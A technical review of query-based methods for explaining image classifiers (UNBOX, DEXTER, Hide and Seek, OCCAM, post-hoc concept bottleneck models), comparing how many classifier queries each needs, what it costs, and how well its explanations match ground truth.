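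Each prompt gets only one image, and two images generated from the same prompt can score differently. If a later image scores higher by chance, the program still reports progress, and the language model attributes the gain to the words it changed last. Averaging over several images per prompt would reduce this noise, but the number of queries rises quickly. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.005 in the scores for each prompt, measuring the difference between two prompts to within 0.002 at 95% confidence would take 49 images per prompt, or 98 queries.

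The clearest failure that Carnemolla and colleagues report is the class "howler monkey". Many ImageNet photographs of this class show dense foliage, and they believe the classifier relies on textures and shapes that are hard to put into words. Rewording the prompt then barely changes the probability, and the search goes back and forth without converging. The search stops after ten successes in a row or 1,000 steps, so one that never succeeds runs for all 1,000. The classes that UNBOX can't explain therefore take the most computing time, at 8.3 GPU-hours each.

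There may be another cause. In the DEXTER experiments, the prompt "a picture of a howler monkey" produced no successes in 100 drawings, even though it contains the correct name. The image generator may not draw howler monkeys in a way that the classifier recognises. If the same is true of FLUX.1-schnell, a larger budget for rewording prompts would not help much.

### What the searches found

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of them, earlier researchers had judged a classifier's five most important internal features to be spurious, meaning that they respond to things that merely accompany the object. For the other 15, all five features responded to the object itself. Carnemolla and colleagues ran the search three times per class on each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which has a very different internal design. These 180 searches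 would have taken between 15 and 1,500 GPU-hours (arithmetic).

The main test joined the five words for each class, turned them into a vector with a text encoder, and measured the vector's similarity to the class name. A second test measured how well the words matched ImageNet validation photographs of the class. CLIPDissect and WWW, two of the methods in the comparison, attach words to units inside the network. They need both the network's weights and a collection of images, whereas DEXTER needs only the weights.

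| Method | Class name, ResNet50 | Class name, ViT | Photographs, ResNet50 | Photographs, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| CLIPDissect | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These are good results for a method that receives only probabilities. UNBOX came closest to the class names on the ViT, while CLIPDissect was clearly better on ResNet50. UNBOX's lead over WWW on ResNet50 is too small to mean much, since UNBOX's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 over the three runs. WWW matched the photographs better on both networks, but WWW and CLIPDissect had used those same validation photographs to choose their words.

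Similarity to the class name shows that the search works, because the search had to find the concept without being told the name. It is an odd measure of what a customer who pays for the search gets from it. A customer who already knows that the class is "snorkel" learns nothing from the word "snorkel". The word "water" would be much more informative, but it would score lower. Carnemolla and colleagues make a similar point about "space bar", a class that the ViT assigns to typing scenes whether or not the key is visible. An accurate description of that behavior would differ from the class name.

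Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether the words UNBOX finds can help repair a classifier. They used Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds, mostly with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A classifier can do well on it by relying on the background and then fail on the exceptions. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 62.6% in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The words UNBOX found included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used these words to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.6%, compared with 89.9% when the same method used the true groups.

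This budget covered more than UNBOX's searches, though. A vision-language model had to describe every high-scoring picture, with one extra model call each, and sorting and retraining need the labelled training pictures. The customer of a commercial service has neither those pictures nor a way to retrain the model. The search was also easier than on ImageNet. It started from "a picture of a bird", and with only two classes the classifier will often give the target class a sizeable probability even for an unrelated picture, so the signals are much stronger from the first step.

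An ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, gives the only evidence about which queries are worth making. On ten classes, the version without the intensity signal or the memory of good prompts and words scored 0.50 for similarity to the class names and 0.30 for similarity to keywords from captions of training pictures. Adding the intensity signal raised only the keyword score, to 0.60. Adding the memory as well raised both scores to 0.90.

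The word probes are part of the memory, so the memory adds queries and also seems to bring the largest gain. Because the full version could send many more queries in the same number of steps, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of remembering from the benefit of a larger query budget. The ten classes also seem to have been easy. If they came from the same 30 and the classifier was ResNet50, the other 20 would have a calculated average of only about 0.51.

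### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

UNBOX searches for anything that raises the probability of a class. A narrower search starts from pictures that already show the object and tests what else affects the score. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for this search. It writes and runs short Python programs that can query the classifier, generate and edit images, and have another model describe what several images have in common. A typical finding is that a vase classifier gives higher scores to vases with flowers in them.

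In each round, the agent proposes hypotheses and tests them with experiments it designs until it reaches a conclusion. A separate language-model call then writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. All 20 prompts include the object, but only the first ten include the suspected attribute. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts another round. In one example, it replaced "educational settings" with "child interaction" as the attribute that raised the score for teddy bears.

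Li and colleagues cap the search at ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four. At 20 queries per round, the checks alone take 40 to 80 queries in those runs and 200 at most. The agent's own experiments add an unreported number of queries. The instructions suggest averaging over five images per prompt to reduce noise, so ten such prompts per round would add 50 queries each round and bring the ten-round total to 700. A full ten-round run costs about $3 and takes 10 to 20 minutes per round on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. If the cost is spread evenly over the rounds, a typical run costs $0.60 to $1.20.

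One of the tools adds far more queries, because it scores every picture in ImageNet and returns the 15 highest to show the agent which real photographs the classifier responds to. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so doing this through a service would take about 60 times as many queries as the ceiling for UNBOX. If the service returned full probability vectors, one pass would cover every class. The tool doesn't need the classifier's weights, but it needs a large collection of suitable photographs, which someone with output-only access may not have. The agent also receives ten of these photographs whenever it reviews a conclusion, so removing the tool would probably affect the results.

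Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers. Each combined an object detector with a second model that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing, such as a beach behind a bird. They measured quality by "predictiveness", the share of 20 new pictures for which the agent's description correctly predicted a high or low score. Predictiveness rose steadily over the rounds. This gives a curve of quality against budget, which UNBOX lacks, although the budget is measured in rounds instead of queries. The agent also did better than the best of ten separate runs without self-checking, which suggests that, for roughly the same number of rounds, building on earlier results works better than starting again.

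Some of that improvement is expected, because the agent decides whether to continue using almost the same test as the predictiveness measure. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the known answer. For classifiers with strong habits, it preferred the agent's description about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The agent also found both attributes in four of five classifiers that required two at once, but in only one of five that accepted either. Li and colleagues think it tends to stop after finding the first.

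Ten pictures per group is a small sample. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two groups of ten has a margin of error of about 0.18 at 95% confidence, so the check can miss moderate effects. Effects measured on generated pictures may also differ in size from those on real photographs, although the direction was the same in every case that Li and colleagues checked. For YOLOv8, an object detector, generated pictures of pedestrians scored 0.54 on average with a crosswalk, the attribute that the agent had found, and 0.33 without one. On real photographs the averages were 0.49 and 0.07, a gap twice as large. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the gap for "wine glass" shrank from 0.06 on generated pictures to 0.01 on real ones.

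Biases in the image generator can also make a search longer. Li and colleagues studied a tie classifier that relied on the presence of a man, using a generator that nearly always produced a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. The more often the generator produced men, the more rounds the agent needed, because it had few images of women for comparison. A search like UNBOX's has the same weakness. If the generator adds water to every picture of a diver, more queries with those pictures will not show whether the classifier responds to the water or the diver.

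### What access to the weights saves

DEXTER does much the same job as UNBOX but uses the classifier's gradients. It starts from an unfinished sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and BERT, a small language model, fills in the blanks. A trainable vector in front of the sentence influences which words BERT fills in. After an image generator turns the completed sentence into a picture, DEXTER computes the gradient of the target probability back through the classifier, the image generator and BERT, and adjusts the vector to raise that probability.

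Each step therefore takes one generated image and one classifier pass, like a basic UNBOX step, but no calls to a large language model. Carnemolla and colleagues report that DEXTER takes about 10 minutes per class on three H100s, or half a GPU-hour. UNBOX can take up to 8.3 GPU-hours, about 17 times as much, although it would use less than DEXTER on an easy class that it finishes in ten steps.

Access to the weights doesn't reduce the number of pictures that the classifier has to process. DEXTER, which has this access, runs for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, depending on the task, while UNBOX runs for at most 1,000. However, DEXTER takes only ten minutes, or 0.12 to 0.6 seconds per step, compared with 15 seconds per step for UNBOX. DEXTER's older and smaller image generator accounts for some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that DEXTER uses a gradient where UNBOX makes two calls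 to a model with 120 billion parameters.

Weak signals were also a problem with gradients. The gradient was often too small to be useful by the time it reached the trainable vector, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second training goal that pulls the search back towards the best words so far. With this goal, the classifier predicted the target class for 75 of 100 pictures generated from the final prompts, up from 12 without it. UNBOX similarly needs a memory, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from searching through words and generated pictures, whatever the level of access.

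UNBOX used a newer image generator and a far larger language model than the other method, so its higher scores in the table above don't show that output-only access is better. A fair comparison would use the same generator and a similar source of words for both methods.

In the DEXTER experiments, searching for a prompt helped mainly for classes with spurious features. For the 15 classes with features of the object itself, the plain prompt "a picture of a" followed by the class name succeeded 86% of the time, and DEXTER's prompts succeeded 88% of the time. For the 15 classes with spurious features, the plain prompt succeeded 43% of the time and DEXTER's prompts 63%. Someone who knows the class names could therefore use 100 queries per class on plain prompts and keep the more demanding search for classes with low success rates. This shortcut would miss some classes with spurious features,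 such as "patio", for which the plain prompt succeeded in all 100 pictures, perhaps because the generator draws patios in their usual surroundings.

Checking a finished explanation also takes few queries and doesn't require access to the classifier's weights. Carnemolla and colleagues added key phrases from DEXTER's written reports to the plain prompts, then generated 100 images per class with the phrases and 100 without. For the snorkel class, adding "young individuals and sharks" raised the number of successes from 41 to 94. The average over all 30 classes rose from 65 to 81; 20 classes improved and three got worse. The check uses 200 queries per class, a fifth of the 1,000 basic queries in a full UNBOX search.

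### Free queries on local classifiers

UNBOX, DEXTER and Li and colleagues' agent all ran on classifiers that the researchers could query for free on their own machines. The researchers had no reason to save queries, and none of the published costs includes a price for queries. The effect of halving the budget on the quality of an explanation is therefore unknown for UNBOX, and is known for the agent only when the budget is counted in rounds.

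A local classifier also has no rate limit. A step with 20 word probes sends 21 queries at once, so it would take over two minutes under a limit of 10 queries a minute. At that rate, the maximum of 21,000 queries for one class works out to 35 hours.

The choice of classifiers may have made the search easier in another way. ImageNet's class names are public, and gpt-oss-120b's training data very probably included them. When the model has to propose a new subject after a string of low scores, it may favour the kinds of objects that ImageNet contains. This would help less with a classifier for machine parts or skin conditions, and the search could take more steps.

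Collecting much of the missing information would require no extra searches. If UNBOX recorded its five best words and the number of queries sent so far every 100 steps, the same 180 searches would show how quickly the descriptions improve and where it makes sense to stop.

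## Experiments that score a given list of concepts

An explainer who starts with a list of concepts can calculate the number of queries before sending any pictures, which is not possible with an UNBOX search. Tokas and colleagues' method, Hide and Seek, takes at most 100 queries per concept. The rest of the work, such as finding photographs that show the concept, runs on the explainer's own computer.

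### How Hide and Seek works

That work relies on SigLIP, an encoder that turns both pictures and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers). A picture and a phrase that describes it get similar vectors. For example, the target class might be "attractive" and the concept "eyeglasses", with photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

1. SigLIP encodes three phrases, such as "a photo of a person with eyeglasses", and the program averages the three vectors.
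2. The program subtracts the average vector of many generic words, because the encoder places all text some distance away from all pictures. It then adjusts the vectors of the listed concepts to make them more distinct from one another.
3. It compares the eyeglasses vector with 16,874 photographs and keeps the 50 most similar.
4. It divides each photograph into patches and marks those that most resemble the concept. A patch counts if its similarity is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for all 50 photographs.
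5. It hides the marked patches in seven different ways and uses the encoder to choose the version whose change best matches the concept.
6. The classifier receives the original and the chosen masked version, and returns the probability of "attractive" for each.
7. The program averages the 50 differences in probability and divides by their spread.

Only step 6 uses queries. The seven versions in step 5 replace the patches with black, white, a neutral average colour, random noise, blurred noise, a blurred copy of the picture, or the same pixels in complementary colours. No single version suits every concept. A black patch removes eyeglasses completely, but the classifier may react to the unnatural patch itself, and black does little to hide black hair. Blurring looks more natural but leaves most of the colour in place. Testing all seven on the classifier would take eight queries per photograph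 instead of two. Leaving the choice to SigLIP avoids the extra queries, but a mask that hides the eyeglasses from SigLIP may not hide them from the classifier.

Scoring 26 concepts for one CelebA class takes 2,600 queries, as calculated earlier. A second experiment used COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, with 103 concepts and 20 target classes such as "apple" and "skateboard". Its 103 × 50 × 2 = 10,300 queries cover all 20 classes if the classifier returns a full probability vector each time. Tokas and colleagues also describe a 143-concept version of the list, which would take 14,300 queries.

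These totals are upper limits, because concepts can share photographs. If all 103 COCO-Stuff concepts shared the same 50 photographs, the total would fall to 5,200. The explainer can also exclude a photograph in which no patch passes the threshold, which saves up to two queries.

Choosing the photographs with an encoder saves far more. Masking all 26 concepts in all 16,874 CelebA photographs would take 16,874 × 27 = 455,598 queries, one for each original and 26 for its masked versions.

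### Agreement with the ground truth

To check the scores, Tokas and colleagues estimated how much each concept really matters to the classifier by masking the concepts along more precise outlines. Such outlines already existed for CelebA. For COCO-Stuff, one model drew boxes around each concept, another traced the outline inside each box, and the program filled it with black. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this ground truth and each method's scores, which is 1 if both put the concepts in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

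The table shows results for ResNet-18, a small image network, on CelebA. It includes TCAV and three post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs), which are substitute models that predict the class from concepts. The encoder or network behind each PCBM is in brackets.

| Method | "Attractive" | "Male" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.702 | 0.528 | 0.615 |
| TCAV | 0.478 | 0.160 | 0.319 |
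| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.320 | 0.096 | 0.208 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | 0.131 | 0.228 | 0.180 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.267 | 0.032 | 0.149 |

Hide and Seek also had the highest correlation on two other networks, with 0.507 and 0.421. On COCO-Stuff, it again had the highest correlation on all three networks, with 0.315, 0.342 and 0.257. The CLIP-based PCBM was only slightly lower on the last of these, with 0.214.

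A rank correlation is easier to judge when converted to the share of pairs ranked correctly. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, 0.615 means that Hide and Seek puts two randomly chosen concepts in the right order about 72% of the time, and 0.315 means about 61% (calculated here). Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The CelebA scores are therefore good enough to pick out the concepts that matter most, but the difference between 20th and 40th place on COCO-Stuff means little. The CelebA figures are also uncertain because they cover only 26 concepts. A correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.43 to 0.86, which includes TCAV's 0.478.

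Some of the disagreement on COCO-Stuff may come from the ground truth. When the researchers compared the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by people, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.67. They also dropped 27 of their original 170 concepts after finding wrong labels in the example pictures. TCAV learns each concept from such examples, whereas Hide and Seek needs only the concept's name.

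The encoder has a large effect too. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP at the same settings lowered the CelebA correlation from 0.615 to 0.237, below TCAV's. Better settings for CLIP raised it to 0.409. On COCO-Stuff, CLIP did slightly better than SigLIP. Tokas and colleagues could choose between encoders because they had a ground truth to test them against. Someone explaining an unfamiliar classifier has no ground truth, so they can't test whether SigLIP also suits images such as X-rays or machine parts.

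### Fewer photographs per concept

Tokas and colleagues also varied the number of photographs per concept. The query counts below are for one CelebA class and for the 103 COCO-Stuff concepts, again assuming no shared photographs.

| Photographs per concept | Queries, CelebA | Correlation, CelebA | Queries, COCO-Stuff | Correlation, COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 780 | 0.603 | 3,090 | 0.269 |
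| 30 | 1,560 | 0.607 | 6,180 | 0.297 |
| 50 | 2,600 | 0.615 | 10,300 | 0.315 |
| 100 | 5,200 | 0.594 | 20,600 | 0.305 |

On CelebA, using 15 photographs instead of 50 reduced the number of queries by 70% and lowered the correlation by 0.012. Changing "a photo showing" to "an image of" in step 1 had a larger effect, lowering the correlation by 0.029. On COCO-Stuff, the smaller sample lowered the correlation by about 15%.

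The result is less surprising than it seems from Hoeffding's inequality, which would guarantee only that the error is at most 0.70 for 15 pairs. Putting concepts in order doesn't require an accurate score for each one, and the 15 photographs are the ones that show the concept most clearly.

That selection is also why doubling the sample from 50 to 100 pictures didn't help. Each extra picture shows the concept less clearly than the ones before it, so the mask is more likely to cover something else. Someone who can pay for 5,200 queries would do better to score a second class or a longer list of concepts.

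For a new classifier, 15 photographs per concept are a reasonable start. The explainer can then add 35 more for the concepts near the top of the list. If ten of the 26 CelebA concepts got the larger sample, the total would be 780 + 10 × 35 × 2 = 1,480 queries. Nobody has tested this two-stage version, and the researchers tested only one type of classifier, ResNet-18.

### Adding a second classifier

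An explainer can store the 50 photographs and their masks and send them to any number of classifiers. The times below are for both CelebA classes on an A100 graphics processor. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Method | Reusable work | Repeated for each classifier | One classifier | Ten classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 232.0 s | 6.0 s | 238.0 s | 292 s |
| TCAV | none | 349.5 s | 349.5 s | 3,495 s |
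| PCBM (CLIP) | 516.6 s | 348.1 s | 864.7 s | 3,998 s |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | 615.2 s | 347.3 s | 962.5 s | 4,088 s |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 844.7 s | 391.7 s | 1,236.4 s | 4,762 s |

Explaining a second classifier adds very little computing for someone with a local copy of each one. A customer of a service, however, has to send the full set of queries again for every new classifier, so ten classifiers at 5,200 queries each require 52,000 queries. The customer also has to repeat the queries when the provider updates its model, because the old version's answers no longer describe the new one.

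Tokas and colleagues reused a concept list in this way for ten captioning models. For each caption, they added up the probabilities of male words such as "he", subtracted those of female words, and measured how the result changed when they hid an object. Hiding a tie made captions less male in nine of the ten models. Captioning 50 photographs for each of 79 objects, with and without the object hidden, works out to 7,900 queries per model and 79,000 in total. One of the ten was GPT-4o, a commercial model with paid queries. The researchers ignored captions without gendered words, so some paid queries would not count toward the score.

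### Testing masks against masks

The correlations above may favor Hide and Seek because it and the ground truth both hide part of a picture and record the drop in probability. Hiding part of a picture can lower the probability whatever that part shows, and then both measurements contain the same error. TCAV doesn't mask anything, so it could rank lower even if it described the classifier equally well.

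Tokas and colleagues ran an extra experiment that doesn't use the masked ground truth. They added a block of solid colour to some of the training pictures, always in the same place and with one colour per class. For each collection they trained 11 classifiers, raising the share of pictures with the block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The more often the block appears, the more a classifier can rely on it and ignore the rest of the picture. Its accuracy on pictures without the block then falls, and the scores for real concepts should shrink as well.

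Hide and Seek's scores were generally smaller for classifiers that relied less on real concepts. Across the 11 classifiers, the correlation between the scores' average size and this reliance was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. None of the PCBMs had a positive correlation on both collections.

This is good evidence that the scores respond to what the classifier uses, but it answers only part of the objection. If a classifier uses only a coloured block, masking other parts of the image won't affect it, so masking random patches might have produced the same decline. The experiment also tests the average size of the scores, while a customer mostly cares about the order of the concepts.

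A more direct control would hide a random area of the same size in each photograph and compare the two drops. It would add one query per photograph, or 1,300 for the 26 CelebA concepts, and raise the total for one class from 2,600 to 3,900.

### Photographs that show the concept

Hide and Seek needs no labels, but each concept must appear in the collection it uses. When Tokas and colleagues replaced CelebA with LFW, another collection of faces, the average correlation fell from 0.615 to 0.571. With UTKFace, it fell to 0.463. UTKFace photographs show little beyond the face itself, so necklaces, hats and bald heads are often outside the frame. The program still returns the 50 closest photographs for "necklace", and the explainer uses up to 100 queries on pictures without one. Looking through the 50 photographs beforehand would prevent this without using any queries.

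Generated images could fill gaps in a collection. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and real pictures of 41 concepts, such as "striped" and "metal". The researchers made 200 pictures per concept with each of three generators and used them in TCAV and a related method, both of which need the classifier's internal activations. They caution that generated pictures can contain artefacts and often vary less than real ones. In Hide and Seek, less varied pictures would make the 50 differences look more consistent than they are, and dividing by their spread would then raise the concept's rank.

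Generating 50 pictures for each of 26 concepts produces 1,300 pictures. At the invented prices from the first section (1 cent per picture and 0.1 cent per query), the pictures would cost $13.00 and the 2,600 queries would cost $2.60.

A mask can cover eyeglasses, but Tokas and colleagues note that it can't cover lighting or happiness, which have no particular place in a picture. An image editor that follows written instructions might be able to change these. Astolfi and colleagues used one to remove grass, roundness and plastic from photographs of golf balls, then measured the drop in the classifier's probability. This is the same subtraction as in Hide and Seek and needs only the classifier's output, but it replaces each masked picture with a generated image, which takes computation to produce. The editor may also change more than the instruction asks for, and removing roundness may leave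 an object that is no longer a golf ball.

If the list contains near-synonyms such as "dog" and "canine", the encoder gives them nearly the same vector, and step 2 may not be able to separate them. The explainer then has to compute two scores that describe one concept.

### Concepts proposed for each photograph

A fixed list can also miss the concept that matters. OCCAM, by Russo and colleagues, avoids this by having a language model propose concepts for each photograph and a second model outline them. A picture of a macaw with the concepts "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw" takes five queries, one for the original and one for each of the four edited versions. Testing the whole CelebA list on one photograph would take 27 queries.

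The advantage is smaller for a whole class, because OCCAM measures a concept only in photographs that show it. If 5% of the photographs show a necklace, 50 measurements of "necklace" require about 1,000 photographs, or 5,000 queries at five per photograph. Those queries also measure other concepts, but Hide and Seek needs only 100 queries for 50 measurements of "necklace".

Free naming also produces near-duplicates. In one example, the concepts with the largest drops for macaws included "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw". All four presumably outline the same bird, so three of the four queries add almost no information. Comparing the outlines before querying would remove most of these repeats.

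Russo and colleagues tested OCCAM on 15,380 photographs per classifier. The number of concepts varies, but if each photograph had four and took five queries, the total would be 76,900 per classifier. On ResNet50, removing the most influential concept lowered the predicted class's probability by 94% on average, compared with 84% for CE-FAM, a method that needs the network's internals. This is weaker evidence for OCCAM than it seems, because hiding a larger area usually lowers the probability more, so a method that always proposed "the whole bird" would score very well while explaining very little about which features the classifier used.

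The results go into a database that links each photograph, concept and drop in probability. A language model can then answer questions about a class from the stored results, without querying the classifier again. In a test on only five classes, human and automated judges rated reports written from the database 4.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.31 for reports based on plain text summaries of the same measurements.

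### When two concepts can replace each other

Scores for single concepts miss cases like the water and the diver's mask, where either one is enough. Tokas and colleagues found a real example in PRUE, a model that marks crop fields using two satellite pictures of the same land, one from planting season and one from harvest. They hid each of 19 land types in the first picture, in the second, and in both. The probability of "field" barely changed when they hid "complex cultivation" in only one picture, but clearly fell when they hid it in both. At 50 locations per land type, the three masked versions and the original take 19 × 50 × 4 = 3,800 queries.

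Here the researchers knew which two things to hide together. Without that knowledge, the explainer has to test pairs of concepts. The 26 CelebA concepts form 325 pairs, and testing each pair on 50 photographs would take 325 × 50 × 2 = 32,500 queries, 12.5 times as many as for single concepts. Each pair also needs photographs that show both concepts, which will be scarce for pairs such as "bald" and "blond hair".

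Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for such combinations directly. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that keep a prediction unchanged and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. Their method doesn't work with output-only access, because it erases concepts from a vector that the classifier computes internally and then runs the final part of the classifier on the altered vector. It therefore has no query count comparable to the ones above.

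An outsider could imitate the simplest version of this search by editing pictures instead of vectors. One classifier in the study had a list of 300 concepts, and the search tried sets of up to two. Without shortcuts, a single photograph would take 1 + 300 + 44,850 = 45,151 queries, nearly all requiring a separate edited picture.

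## Experiments that explain a substitute model trained on the classifier's answers

With direct scoring, every new concept, pair of concepts or photograph needs its own queries. To build a substitute model, the explainer sends a fixed set of pictures to the classifier, stores the answers, and trains a model to reproduce them, if the provider's terms allow it. Examining the substitute, including its weights, then takes no further queries. But the explanation describes the substitute, which may produce the classifier's answers in a different way.

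### How a concept substitute works

The PCBMs that scored poorly against Hide and Seek are substitutes of this kind. They build on the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), where one part of a model turns a picture into concept values and another part predicts the answer from those values alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include "bone spurs" and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. Training such a model normally requires concept labels for every picture. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoided most of this labelling by adding the concept step to an already trained network.

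For the class "attractive", an outsider could use the method as follows:

1. The explainer sends a collection of face photographs to the classifier and stores the probability of "attractive" for each.
2. An encoder on the explainer's own computer, such as CLIP, turns each photograph into a vector f(x).
3. Each concept also gets a vector c. It can come from the encoder's version of a word such as "eyeglasses", or from a boundary between 50 pictures with eyeglasses and 50 without.
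4. The program calculates how far each photograph's vector points in the direction of each concept. This is the concept value, ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖².
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the stored answers from the concept values, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
6. The explainer reads the weight of "eyeglasses" as its concept score.

Only step 1 uses queries. The original experiments used none, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had access to the networks' internals and fitted the formula to the true labels. Someone who can see only the classifier's outputs has to replace the network's internal vector with one from another encoder, and the true labels with the classifier's answers.

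The weight also differs from a direct concept score because it describes how the answer varies with eyeglasses across ordinary photographs, while a direct score measures how the answer changes when the eyeglasses are removed. If people with eyeglasses in the collection also tend to be older, the weight for eyeglasses can include some of the effect of age. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that their weights may not reflect causal effects.

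### How many answers the fit needs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 250 to 500 photographs for problems with five classes, 2,000 for skin lesions, and up to 10,000 for the 20 COCO-Stuff classes. If a classifier's answers replaced the labels, each photograph would require one query.

Tokas and colleagues trained a CLIP-based PCBM on all 162,770 photographs in CelebA's training set, about 63 times the 2,600 queries that Hide and Seek needs for one class. They ran the classifier on their own machine and had no reason to limit queries, so the fit may not have needed that many photographs.

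A rough calculation suggests that far fewer would do. With 26 concepts, the formula has 27 unknown numbers per class: 26 weights and a constant. Suppose its predictions miss the classifier's probabilities by a standard deviation of 0.2, and overlap between the concepts makes the variance of each weight five times larger. For an ordinary linear fit to 2,600 answers, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 0.2 × √5 / √2,600 ≈ 0.017

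This is the uncertainty in how much the probability changes when a concept value rises by one standard deviation. It is small enough to distinguish most concepts that matter from those that don't, using the same query budget as direct scoring. More answers would reduce the uncertainty further, but they wouldn't help if a weighted sum of these concepts describes the classifier poorly.

### When a substitute pays off

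A substitute saves queries when

training queries / queries for one direct explanation < number of explanations wanted

In the CelebA comparison, the substitute takes 162,770 queries and a direct explanation takes 2,600. Since 162,770 / 2,600 = 62.6, the substitute needs fewer queries in total from the 63rd explanation onward. This count includes only explanations that would need new direct queries. Explaining another class usually adds none, because the same 2,600 queries score every class if the classifier returns full probability vectors. Using another list of concepts requires new direct queries, because each new concept has to be hidden and the classifier queried again, while the substitute can reuse its stored answers.

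The table gives the calculated minimum number of explanations at which a substitute needs fewer queries than direct scoring. The calculation applies the training sizes above to the CelebA list of 26 concepts and assumes that each size is large enough. The short version of direct scoring takes 780 queries and uses 15 photographs per concept instead of 50.

| Training queries | Concept lists at 2,600 queries each | Concept lists at 780 queries each | Single photographs at 27 queries each |
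|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 13 | 371 |
| 162,770 | 63 | 209 | 6,029 |

Direct scoring is usually better for a single list of concepts. A substitute makes more sense for someone who expects to try many lists or explain thousands of individual photographs. For one photograph, multiplying each concept's weight by the photograph's value for that concept shows which concepts raised or lowered the substitute's prediction, although Tokas and colleagues treat PCBMs as a method for whole classes only. Both methods need a new set of queries whenever the provider updates the classifier.

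### Matching answers for different reasons

A classifier might recognise "snorkel" mainly by the water, and its substitute by the snorkel itself. If nearly all snorkel photographs show both, the two models will agree on nearly all of them. But the substitute would give "water" a low weight, so the explanation would miss the feature the classifier relies on most.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how little the concepts may contribute to a match. They trained bottleneck models on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, and replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" or with vocabulary from Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85%. The reason is that these models use one linear step from the picture's vector to the concept values and another from the concept values to the classes. Two linear steps in a row amount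 to a single one:

W₂ (W₁ f(x)) = (W₂W₁) f(x) = W f(x)

With enough concepts, the second step can undo the first and classify the picture from the original vector, so the names attached to the values in between don't affect the result. The experiment used true labels, but the same algebra applies to a classifier's answers.

A list of 26 concepts leaves less room for this problem than the 2,500 random strings in the experiment, but it may not remove it. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out that the vectors for real pictures probably vary in far fewer independent directions than they have entries. If so, a modest number of random concepts can preserve most of the vectors' information.

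Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear function to the concept step so that the two steps no longer collapse into one. With this change, the model scored 85.5% on ImageNet100 with relevant concepts and about 25 points lower, or about 60%, with random words. Guessing among 100 classes would score 1%, so the meaningless concepts still carried a lot of information about the class. The model had also learned from the outputs of a second classifier, much as a substitute does, and Tapli and colleagues say that such models still need testing for this kind of leakage.

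A substitute model can match the original more closely without explaining it any better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid model, which keeps the fitted concept weights and adds a correction calculated from the full vector. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the hybrid raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original model's 70.1%. The concept weights stayed exactly the same, so the higher accuracy did not reflect a better explanation.

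A user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues gives some evidence that a PCBM's weights can reveal its reliance on irrelevant concepts. They trained PCBMs on pictures in which one class always appeared with something unrelated, such as keyboards with cats. Thirty volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for that class and removed those that seemed irrelevant. This raised accuracy on new pictures of the class from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. However, the PCBMs had learned this reliance directly from the biased pictures, and the study didn't test whether a PCBM can reveal what another classifier relies on.

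The coloured-block experiment by Tokas and colleagues comes closer to answering that question, with discouraging results. As a CelebA classifier relied more on the block, the scores for real concepts should have shrunk. The weights of the PCBM with a ResNet-18 encoder grew instead, with a correlation of −0.84, and jumped when every training picture contained the block. The CLIP-based PCBM had a correlation of 0.71 on CelebA but −0.62 on COCO-Stuff. Tokas and colleagues don't report how often the substitutes agreed with the classifier, so the substitutes may have imitated it badly, or imitated it well while using the wrong concepts.

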